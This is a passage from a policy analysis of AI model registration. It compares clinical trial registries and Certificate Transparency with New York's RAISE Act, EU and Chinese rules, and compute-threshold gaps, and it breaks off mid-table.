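The registry grew by 73%, from 13,153 entries to 22,714, counting observational studies. The number of organisations registering trials nearly tripled, from 667 to 1,969, and by October they included all 20 of the largest drug companies.

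The journals' refusal is the most likely cause. Registrations peaked around the deadline, and they rose most among universities, whose researchers need publications for their careers. Companies also registered many trials that the 1997 law didn't cover, which made up 45% of their new entries, compared with 4% of the entries they had in May. Hidden safety problems with the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had also increased the pressure on companies, but they don't explain why so many university researchers registered in the same few weeks.

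The peak was partly a backlog, since trials that had been running for years all had the same deadline. A Japanese registry had a similar peak in September 2005, but *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that it then received fewer than 40 registrations a month until May 2008. Japan had made registration a condition of applying for its health research grants in April 2007, more than a year before the numbers began to recover. Worldwide, the increase lasted, and researchers registered 23,384 trials in 2013, up from 3,294 in 2004.

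Many trials were still published without being registered. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites two later studies, one of which found that 28% of trials in ten leading medical journals were unregistered. The other found 39% among published trials in MEDLINE, a much broader index. Researchers could evidently publish an unregistered trial in a less strict journal. The 28% figure also suggests that some of the leading journals either didn't require registration or weren't enforcing the requirement.

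### Entries that say "investigational drug"

A gatekeeper that checks only whether an entry exists may get uninformative ones. In May 2005, 91% of Merck's entries in the field for a drug's name had a generic phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the name. Merck had corrected nearly all of these by October, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11% of Pfizer's were still uninformative.

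Companies differed even more in how often they filled in an optional field for the trial's primary outcome, the main effect it was designed to measure. This matters because researchers who don't commit to an outcome can later pick whichever looks best. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 new trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Across all companies, 24% of new entries left it blank. Zarin and colleagues reviewed completed fields from the ten largest drug companies and found that 17% were vague.

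According to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, the editors had made clear that they would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. Checking for this takes more work, because someone has to read the entry and know enough to judge it. An AI registry could automate part of the work, for example by checking compute figures with the rule of six.

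Ensuring accuracy is even harder. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the results of large, late-stage trials in the registry with the versions in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. The journals published these papers even though they could have checked the manuscripts against the registry entries.

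### What happened when the law asked for results

A 2007 US law went further than the journals. It required sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to register most trials of FDA-regulated products beyond the earliest phase. Sponsors also had to submit the results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The government didn't fully clarify which trials the law covered until a rule took effect in January 2017. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing trial.

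DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of the trials on time and for 63.8% when late reports are included. Companies did better than universities, while trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%. Compliance had stopped improving in July 2018. DeVito and colleagues suggest that sponsors ignored the law because regulators seemed to be taking no action against anyone.

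By 2026, reporting had improved somewhat at most. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covered, compared with about 36% in 2019, but the two analyses selected trials differently. On 30 March, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED (2026), which campaigns for trial reporting, thought this was the first time most of the institutions had heard from the FDA about the duty to report. Formal action has been much rarer. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reports that the latest letters, in October, went to two companies.

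Compliance was far higher where the sponsor needed something from the agency. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. All 41 trials that the 2007 law covered were in the registry and had results there, and sponsors submitted 32 of the 41 sets of results within 30 days of the drug's approval. Among trials that the law didn't yet cover, 64% were in the registry and 10% had results there. The sample is small, and some of the older trials may have predated the registry. Still, these companies needed FDA approval to sell their drugs, so a missing entry was much more likely to cause them trouble.

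Even a badly enforced law seems to have some effect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found registry results for 46% of the universities' trials, compared with 77% in a study of trials covered by US reporting mandates. But the law can't account for most of the registry. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and the law didn't cover most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

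A journal can withhold publication until the researcher registers, but it loses that leverage once the paper is out. An AI buyer that checks for an entry only when it signs a contract would likewise lose its leverage over later updates. If developers are supposed to confirm their entries twice a year, the buyer should check again before each renewal or large payment.

### How browsers came to require public certificate logs

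A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files, and each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. An authority on the list can usually issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, a widely trusted authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept connections from Iran.

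Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible by putting them in public logs. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. The authority submits a certificate to a log, usually shortly before or after issuing it. The log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its public record. In the simplest arrangement, the authority embeds the timestamp in the certificate. When someone visits the site, the browser checks that the signature belongs to a log it recognises. The site's owner can search the logs for certificates they didn't request and have them revoked.

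The operator of a log can't quietly delete a certificate, because changing or removing any certificate changes a single hash computed from all of them. The log's software hashes each certificate, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator needs to supply only one hash for each round of pairing, or about 20 hashes for a log of a million certificates and 30 for a billion.

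The logs held few certificates when the first standard appeared in 2013. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) reports that these came mainly from Google and Go Daddy. Google then used Chrome's large share of the browser market to increase logging in stages. From early 2015, Chrome displayed a company's legal name beside the web address only if its certificate was logged, and most authorities began logging that type of certificate. From June 2016, Chrome rejected new unlogged certificates from Symantec, one of several authorities that had issued certificates improperly. Google planned to extend the rule to all authorities in October 2017 but eventually applied it to certificates issued after 30 April 2018.

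By 2018, more than 60% of encrypted web traffic came with proof of logging. Older certificates were still exempt, so this figure understates the rule's eventual effect. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, virtually all publicly trusted authorities now log certificates by default. This statement doesn't measure the share of certificates that are logged, but authorities have little reason to issue unlogged ones. Apple's Safari also adopted the requirement, and *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) puts the two browsers' combined market share at over 90%.

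Certificate logging met the four requirements better than trial registration did. A public website can hardly avoid Chrome, which checks every connection automatically, without any effort by the visitor. Refusal is credible because the software blocks the connection without anyone having to decide. Competition from other browsers was a weakness at first. No other major browser enforced the rule in mid-2018, and some users who saw Chrome's warning switched browsers. But few users saw it, because a small number of certificate authorities handled logging for millions of sites. Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, credit this arrangement and the staged introduction for the low error rate. They also think the scheme might have failed if only smaller companies had backed it.

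This success gave Google a lot of control. In 2018, Chrome required at least one timestamp from a log run by Google and one from a log run by someone else. Google wrote the rule, enforced it and ran some of the logs that certificate authorities needed. Requiring a second operator limited this power, because both would have had to cooperate to hide a certificate. An AI registry could likewise be kept by a different organisation from the one that refuses to deal with the unregistered.

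### Business customers as checkers

McKernon and colleagues propose requiring every business customer to look up a large model's public identifier before using it. The duty would start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, and fines would increase with the scale of use and the size of the firm. They think prosecuting private individuals wouldn't be worth the effort. They compare the duty to US rules that require pharmacies to check that a prescriber has a licence and employers to check that a worker may work in the country.

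If the law required businesses to check that a model is registered before buying it, a developer could hardly sell to businesses without facing the check, and competing buyers would all have the same duty. Searching the registry would take seconds, but a hospital that buys an appointment assistant may not know which model runs inside it, and the supplier may change the model from month to month. The duty would also apply only to models above the registry's threshold, so a buyer who finds no entry can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was too small. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to solve this by guaranteeing to large clients that a model is either registered or exempt. A public list of exempt models would help smaller customers, who can't negotiate such guarantees.

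The main weakness is that officials may not fine customers. Suppose a firm gains $100,000 a year from using an unregistered model, and officials catch 2% of such firms each year. The fine would have to exceed $5 million before the firm expected to lose money. The FDA's record suggests that the real rate could be lower than 2%. Customers might still comply more than this calculation implies, because large companies have compliance departments that follow rules regardless of the odds of a fine.

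Without a law, the same check is much less effective. If a single buyer accounts for 3% of a developer's income of 100, the developer loses at most 3 by not registering, even if that buyer always checks and always refuses unregistered models. That is less than the net registration cost of 4. Twenty such buyers acting together could make registration worthwhile, but each would be tempted to make an exception for the model it most wanted.

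Checks by buyers can't reach a developer that uses a model only internally, because that model has no buyers. Chrome's rule has a similar gap because, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, it doesn't apply to certificates that an organisation issues for its own systems. That gap is fairly harmless, since other people's browsers don't trust those certificates unless configured to. The gap is more serious for AI because an internal model can still harm outsiders.

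A business can download the weights of an open model without dealing with a seller, so no seller can refuse to supply it, but a duty on users would still apply. If the developer does not want to register the model, every user has to stop using it or break the law, although none of them can supply the missing information. A registry could let a large user or a hosting company register the model in the developer's place and mark any missing details as unknown. Renamed copies would still go undetected unless officials compared the models themselves.

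Requiring buyers to check for registration works relatively well on foreign suppliers, because a government can't easily fine a developer that has no office in the country but can fine the domestic firms that buy from it. Foreign developers that want to sell in the country then have a reason to register. The others will leave, and domestic firms will lose access to models that their competitors abroad can still use.

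### Governments, cloud providers, insurers and repositories

Other organisations could set their own conditions. The table gives a judgement of how well each would meet the four requirements if it acted without a general law.

| Gatekeeper | Hard to avoid | Cheap to check | Credible refusal | Rivals refuse too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government buyers | For developers that want public contracts | Yes, as part of a tender | Weak once an office relies on the model | No, private customers still buy |
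| Cloud providers | For developers that rent chips | Yes, they know the customer and its usage | Weak against the largest customers | Only if the big providers agree |
| Insurers | Where a law or contract requires cover | Yes, at each renewal | Good if unregistered models cause more claims | Only if they see the same risk |
| Model repositories | For developers of open models who want to be found | For blank fields but not false ones | Fairly good, since one upload matters little | No, developers can host files themselves |

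Governments can impose one condition on many offices at once, but officials may exempt themselves when the rule becomes inconvenient. US government sponsors had the worst on-time record under a clinical trial law that their own government was supposed to enforce.

Cloud providers could check whether a developer has registered. They also know roughly how much computing power each customer has used, so they could notice if a developer registered a much smaller training run than it paid for. But making registration a condition of cloud contracts would put OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, at a disadvantage to Google and Meta, which mostly train on their own.

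Insurers would have a commercial reason to care about the content of a registry entry, because they pay if the model causes damage. They could also charge unregistered developers more instead of refusing to cover them, which is easier to sustain than a ban. If registering costs a developer less than it saves in premiums, the developer registers without any threat. But the largest technology companies can cover most losses themselves and might not buy the insurance.

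A repository such as Hugging Face would be the natural place to require developers to record a model's lineage. It could refuse a derived model until the developer named its parent or confirmed a suggested one. If nobody checked the answers, developers in a hurry would type "custom model", just as Merck typed "investigational drug" in the clinical registry. It might work better to start with a softer rule, like Chrome's first one. The site could rank models with a verified parent higher in its search results, and only later block uploads that don't name a parent.

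### Chips for developers that accept oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a condition on the supply of chips instead of on sales. Governments would allow a company to accumulate large numbers of the newest AI chips only if it accepted oversight of its largest training runs. The company would notify the government before such a run, describe its security, report its large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The proposal is aimed at the five to ten biggest companies and at runs above about 10^26 FLOP.

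Unlike a check by model buyers, requiring registration to buy AI chips reaches developers that keep their models to themselves. The requirement is also hard to avoid because many steps of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, by Belfield's count, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the international Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Registration is easy to check at the first sale but harder after a resale, so checking depends on good chip records.

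Data centres with a standing US authorisation to receive chips already have to report twice a year as a condition of access, although the reports cover only hardware. An operator that stopped reporting would risk losing a supply of chips that it can't easily replace. Adding a field for large training runs to these reports would be a much smaller step than founding a new registry.

Denying a company new chips takes time to have an effect. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the company's share will fall to 38% of its former level after one year and 15% after two. This is a serious penalty for a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, but in the meantime the company can still use the chips it already has for undeclared runs.

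Chip suppliers probably wouldn't voluntarily refuse to sell to unregistered AI companies. A journal that rejects an unregistered trial loses one manuscript out of many, while a chip maker that turned away one of the largest AI companies would lose a noticeable part of its revenue to a rival. Because AI development is concentrated in a few companies, developers are easy to count but hard for suppliers to refuse. Belfield therefore relies on governments to impose the condition, which would make registration compulsory for any company that wants to build the largest models.

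Belfield suggests an agreement for foreign developers, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the newest chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Suppliers would not have to judge each foreign customer, but a country that expected to be refused certification would have a strong reason to make its own chips, which would be outside the scheme. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large, concentrated stocks of chips.

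Making registration a condition of sale, publication or access would give whoever controls the condition great power over the industry. Belfield's version could eventually include government approval before each large run, which would make it a licence. Officials could delay a company's application to help a competitor they favour, or add conditions unrelated to safety. A narrower version would make supply depend only on a complete registry entry, with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal to a court. Developers would then have less reason to fear registering, and a company with an unpopular model could still buy chips.

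## What compulsory AI registration covers

A law can make developers register even if no buyer, publisher or chip supplier asks them to. The registry's coverage then depends on whom the law includes, how many of them comply and what they have to enter. Coverage on paper is the share of the field that the law includes. Coverage in fact counts only correct and current entries:

coverage in fact = p · f · g

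Here p is the coverage on paper, f is the share of those included that file, and g is the share of filings that give the needed information correctly. Suppose a law includes 80% of large models, developers file for 64% of those, and 90% of the filings give the right compute figure. The registry would then have a correct compute figure for 46% of large models. The 64% is about the share of US clinical trials whose sponsors had reported legally required results in DeVito and colleagues' study. If the form has no question about compute, g is zero, and so is the coverage in fact.

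### New York registers companies, not models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one or starts to. Only large frontier developers, meaning those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have to register. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, opened an online portal for these developers on 10 November 2026. In its guidance, the department tells them to register by 1 January, according to the National Law Review.

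New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the registration section of the state code, requires a company to file all its business names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts for officials. A private company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years, while a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. Companies must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or a frontier model is transferred.

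The list doesn't include a model's name, training compute, training data or parent model. New York's registry of developers will therefore work mainly as a contact list, and it won't help anyone trace a model or measure the growth of compute.

DIGIT could ask for more, because a filing must contain "all the information required by the office" and the act lets DIGIT make further rules. DIGIT might not need a new law to add a compute field, though a company could argue in court that the legislature intended only the items it listed.

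DIGIT must publish the names of companies that have filed, without their contacts. A buyer will be able to check whether a developer is registered but will have to look elsewhere for information about its models. When a frontier developer releases a frontier model, the act requires it to publish a short report on its website with the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Someone could combine these reports with DIGIT's list to make a fairly good public catalogue of the registered companies' frontier models, but it would have no compute figures, because the reports don't have to include them.

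Other information goes only to officials. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers also send DIGIT a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The public can't obtain the incident reports through New York's freedom of information law. From 2028, DIGIT will produce an anonymised annual summary for the governor and legislative leaders.

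### The fine for not registering

The RAISE Act's best-known penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. According to the act's text, published by the New York State Senate, the Attorney General can seek them when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework.

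After a hearing, DIGIT can impose a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to register, plus any unpaid share of DIGIT's running costs. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The Attorney General might also argue that the missing filing is a required document, so the larger penalties apply. No court has considered this argument yet. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against unregistered companies.

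The daily penalty clause also has a drafting flaw. It penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A judge would probably work out what the legislature meant, but a company's lawyers could use the flaw to delay a case.

The daily fine may matter less than the rule that an unregistered large developer can't lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A company that sells to banks and law firms there would have trouble explaining to them why it was breaking the law rather than registering basic information such as its address.

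### Who New York leaves out

The revenue limit excludes companies with a lot of investment but little revenue. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $138 million, which a start-up could raise before it had any customers. The original version of New York's RAISE Act, as described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. That version would have covered this start-up, but the final version doesn't require it to register.

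The start-up would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. But DIGIT would have no filing showing that the company existed, and the Attorney General's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The limit is also based on the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't have to register until 2028.

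Companies that alter someone else's model are harder to classify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says firms that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models aren't frontier developers. But the act counts the compute used in "the original training run" and in any later fine-tuning. One could read this to mean that a firm that slightly fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has made a frontier model of its own. The National Law Review advises firms that fine-tune models to look at this more closely. On that reading, hundreds of firms might qualify as frontier developers, though few would have enough revenue to be required to register.

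Compulsory registration covers some internal use. McKernon and colleagues' design requires registration only before a model's release, while New York's duty also applies to developing or operating a model, as long as some of that happens in New York. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, the act doesn't apply. But if an engineer in the company's New York office works on the model, the state could argue that the company partly developed it there.

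Developers based abroad are not exempt if their models operate in New York, though the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The act does exempt academic research at the state's accredited universities. Its definition of a developer includes only non-governmental bodies, so the act wouldn't cover a model that a government laboratory trained for its own use.

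### What developers notify in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires information about the model itself. The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they often know before training starts that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission can be notified months before the model is released.

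The provider has to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means giving a compute figure. It can also argue that the model doesn't pose the systemic risks the law presumes, though the Commission can disagree. The notification is confidential, but the Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. Providers of those models have further duties, and following the code of practice mentioned earlier is one way to meet them.

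These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that's €600 million, far more than New York's $1,000 a day.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. This could bring in a small but capable model, but the Commission would have to find out about it without a notification. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to such models.

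Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning rarely takes nearly that much, so the scheme would record almost none of the chains of derived models that investigators want to follow.

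The EU rules mainly cover models that a provider places on the European market. They don't cover research and prototypes before release, or systems used only for military purposes. A foreign company that offers a model in the EU must appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact and a way to pursue the company.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also sets up a database of high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Providers enter their contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, and the countries where they offer it. Public authorities register their own use of such systems. Anyone can search most of the database, but the entries for policing, migration and border control are in a restricted section.

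The form has no field for training compute or for the general-purpose model inside the product. If 40 recruitment tools used the same faulty model, an official couldn't identify them from the completed forms. The database could still help a job applicant find out who made the software that rejected her.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment and lending. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Until the duty to register starts, a buyer can infer almost nothing from a missing entry.

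### China's filings

China requires companies to file details of AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules in force since March 2022 cover recommendation algorithms and similar services. Companies must file the service's name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Further rules in 2023 added generative AI services offered to the public, which also need a security assessment.

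In practice, the developer of a public chatbot completes the generative AI filing before launch, and officials can delay the service while they review its training data and test its answers. The filing therefore works much like a licence. An application that calls an already filed model goes through a simpler registration with local officials, who learn which model it runs on. The New York form doesn't include this information.

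The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had counted 302 filed generative AI services and 105 applications with the simpler registration by the end of 2024. Filed services reached 346 by the end of March 2025, and the number has presumably grown a good deal since. The public can see the names of the services and the companies behind them, but not the safety tests.

The fines in the 2022 rules are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The power to suspend a service or prevent its launch is a much bigger threat.

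China's rules set no compute threshold, so a small company may have to file for a customer-service chatbot. The rules exclude anyone who doesn't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains an enormous model for its own research doesn't have to file. Hundreds of Chinese entries are therefore less useful for ruling out hidden training runs than a complete list of a few dozen large clusters.

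### Reports without a registry in California and Illinois

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's act. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish reports on new models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and model reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York gives them 72 hours to report one.

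California has no registration form. A researcher can collect the reports from companies' websites, but if a company has published nothing, she can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has no model above the threshold. New York's list of registrants will partly solve this for both states, because it will show which large developers consider themselves covered.

Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent compliance audits. An auditor could check a company's compute records, which the public can't do from the company's website. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But with transparency alone, outsiders still have to work out which companies should have reported.

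| Rule | Who is covered | What they enter | Who can see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act registration | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, with a model developed or used in the state | Company names, addresses, owners and contacts | The public sees the list of companies, without contacts | $1,000 a day for not registering; $1 million, then $3 million, for other breaches |
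| EU, notification | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Evidence of compute, and any argument against systemic risk | The Commission, which must publish a list of the models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, high-risk database | Products for listed uses, from December 2027 | Provider, purpose, short description, countries | Mostly public | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
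| China, algorithm and generative AI filings | Public services that could influence opinion | Company, service, type of algorithm, safety assessment | The public sees the list of services | Suspension; fines of up to 100,000 yuan |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No registry entry; reports on the company's website | The public, except for incident reports | $1 million per violation |

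### The US rule that asked about clusters

The US government briefly had a rule much closer to a compute registry than anything in the table. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report planned and current training runs above 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report who held the weights, how they protected them and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

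Owners of large clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre with fast connections, or about 100,000 H100s. This rule would have missed many clusters able to do a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which takes only a third as many chips. Officials could have learned of such a run only if the developer reported it.

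The reports went to the Commerce Department and weren't public. In September 2024 the department proposed turning the duty into a regular quarterly survey, but it never finished the rule. Because the duty depended on a presidential order, President Trump was able to end it by revoking that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Federal bills and the states

Congress may override the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes.

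Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress starts in early January 2027, so Trahan would have to introduce hers again. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a light national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so New York's stays in force unless a court or Congress intervenes.

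Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT can let developers meet the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule, as long as they send DIGIT copies. The act has no similar provision for registration, so a federal law on incident reporting wouldn't by itself end the New York registry. Chip-tracking bills, which lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence bill in November, wouldn't end it either.

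### How many models pass each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). Very roughly, half or more of the models above the EU threshold would fall below the American one. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is compatible with these forecasts.

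A fixed threshold includes more models each year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest run so far, and found that it would include only about 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the workload stable for a small office like DIGIT. But officials can apply a moving threshold only if they know the size of the largest run, and developers have disclosed little about their recent runs.

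The thresholds also exclude more capable models over time, because developers learn to get the same results with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose a model released in February 2025, about 23 months before New York's act takes effect, took exactly 10^26 FLOP to train. At that rate, a developer could match it in January 2027 with

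10^26 / 2^(23/8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a seventh of New York's threshold and still above the EU's. The estimate is uncertain because Ho and colleagues put the halving time at anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and because they used models trained only up to 2023. Even with a 14-month halving time, the new model would be well below New York's threshold. But if the older model had taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the same halving time would put the new one at about 1.3 × 10^26, which the act would still cover.

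For example, the earlier estimate for the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, just under 10^25 FLOP, is less than a tenth of New York's threshold. Unless later training added much more compute, the act would exclude the model wherever its developer was based.

### Compute spent after training

New York counts the computing power used for the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and getting scores. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on text and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model, though the original run alone would not. An outsider who applied the rule of six to the text alone would estimate 6 × 10^25 and think the developer was exempt.

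New York and the EU don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions toward their thresholds. A developer can let a model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer instead of 1,000, which takes roughly 100 times as much compute. This often gives better answers to hard problems, but the model's registered training compute stays the same. Two models with identical registry entries could differ a lot in what they can do, and a developer just under the threshold could improve its model considerably without having to tell anyone.

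Distillation is another gap. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small one much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The original RAISE Act counted a small model as a frontier model if distilling it from a frontier model had cost at least $5 million, but the final text has no such rule. If OpenAI distils one of its own models, it still has to register because of the large model, but another company that distils the same model may not have to.

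### Who has registered so far

As written, New York's act should bring most of the largest companies into its registry. All five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates belong to groups with far more than $500 million in revenue, and all five probably have models above 10^26 FLOP. The five used about 38% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. The act doesn't name any companies, but reports on the portal in The Paypers and Infobae say OpenAI and Anthropic have to register.

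There is no public evidence that either has done so. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post written two days after the portal opened, reported that the portal required a login and that the state's announcement named no registered companies. DIGIT doesn't have to publish a list until 1 January, so the lack of public names in November didn't suggest that companies were refusing to register. Registering takes little work and reveals few secrets, so I expect nearly all the companies that clearly qualify to do it.

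Enforcement is just starting. DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit had an incoming leader and was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A few officials can easily check on ten famous companies, but they may never hear of a little-known company that has passed 10^26 FLOP, because the act doesn't require cloud providers to report their customers.

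An outsider could compare the European Commission's list of models with a catalogue such as Epoch AI's. If a model is only in the catalogue, the developer might not have notified the Commission, or Epoch AI's estimate might be too high. The Commission can find out which by asking the developer.

China probably has the highest compliance among the services its rules cover, because officials can block a public chatbot from launching instead of having to find and fine its developer afterwards. That power only works if the developer wants to launch, so it doesn't affect models kept inside the company.

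## When voluntary registration is not enough

New York, the EU and China have made some registration compulsory, but the existence of these laws doesn't show that voluntary registration would have failed. The argument for compulsion has four premises:

1. The intended use of the registry needs a certain coverage.
2. Voluntary and conditional registration level off below that coverage.
3. Those who stay out are the ones who matter for that use.
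4. A legal duty would close the gap at an acceptable cost.

A government can accept this argument for one use of a registry and reject it for another. For example, it might keep a contact list voluntary but require owners to register large computing clusters.

### Whether a use needs so much coverage

Opponents of mandatory registration can object that most registries, like a contact list, become a little more useful with each new entry. If so, someone may have chosen the required percentage only so that voluntary schemes would miss it.

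This objection holds for contact lists and rough statistics, where the first premise is probably false. It fails when a registry is used to show that nobody is secretly doing a large training run, because even a small unregistered share of the world's chips could be enough for one.

Officials can also look for hidden training runs using power records, satellite images and tips from employees. These methods make a partial registry more useful, because investigators can skip the data centres it already accounts for. Partial coverage can therefore be enough for a government that only wants to know where to look, but not for one that wants to assure another country that no hidden run exists.

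### A voluntary registry that stopped growing

The second premise is hard to test on AI schemes because they are new. The Hiroshima framework received 19 reports in its first round and 31 in its second, and an optimist could expect further growth. Medical journals and web browsers also raised coverage a great deal without a new law.

The US registry of greenhouse-gas emissions is older and has a longer record. Section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 directed the Department of Energy to collect voluntary reports of emissions and of actions that reduced them. The first reports covered 1994. The table shows four of the ten years of figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2003* (2005).

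| Year covered | Organisations reporting | Projects reported | Direct reductions claimed (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 108 | 634 | 63 |
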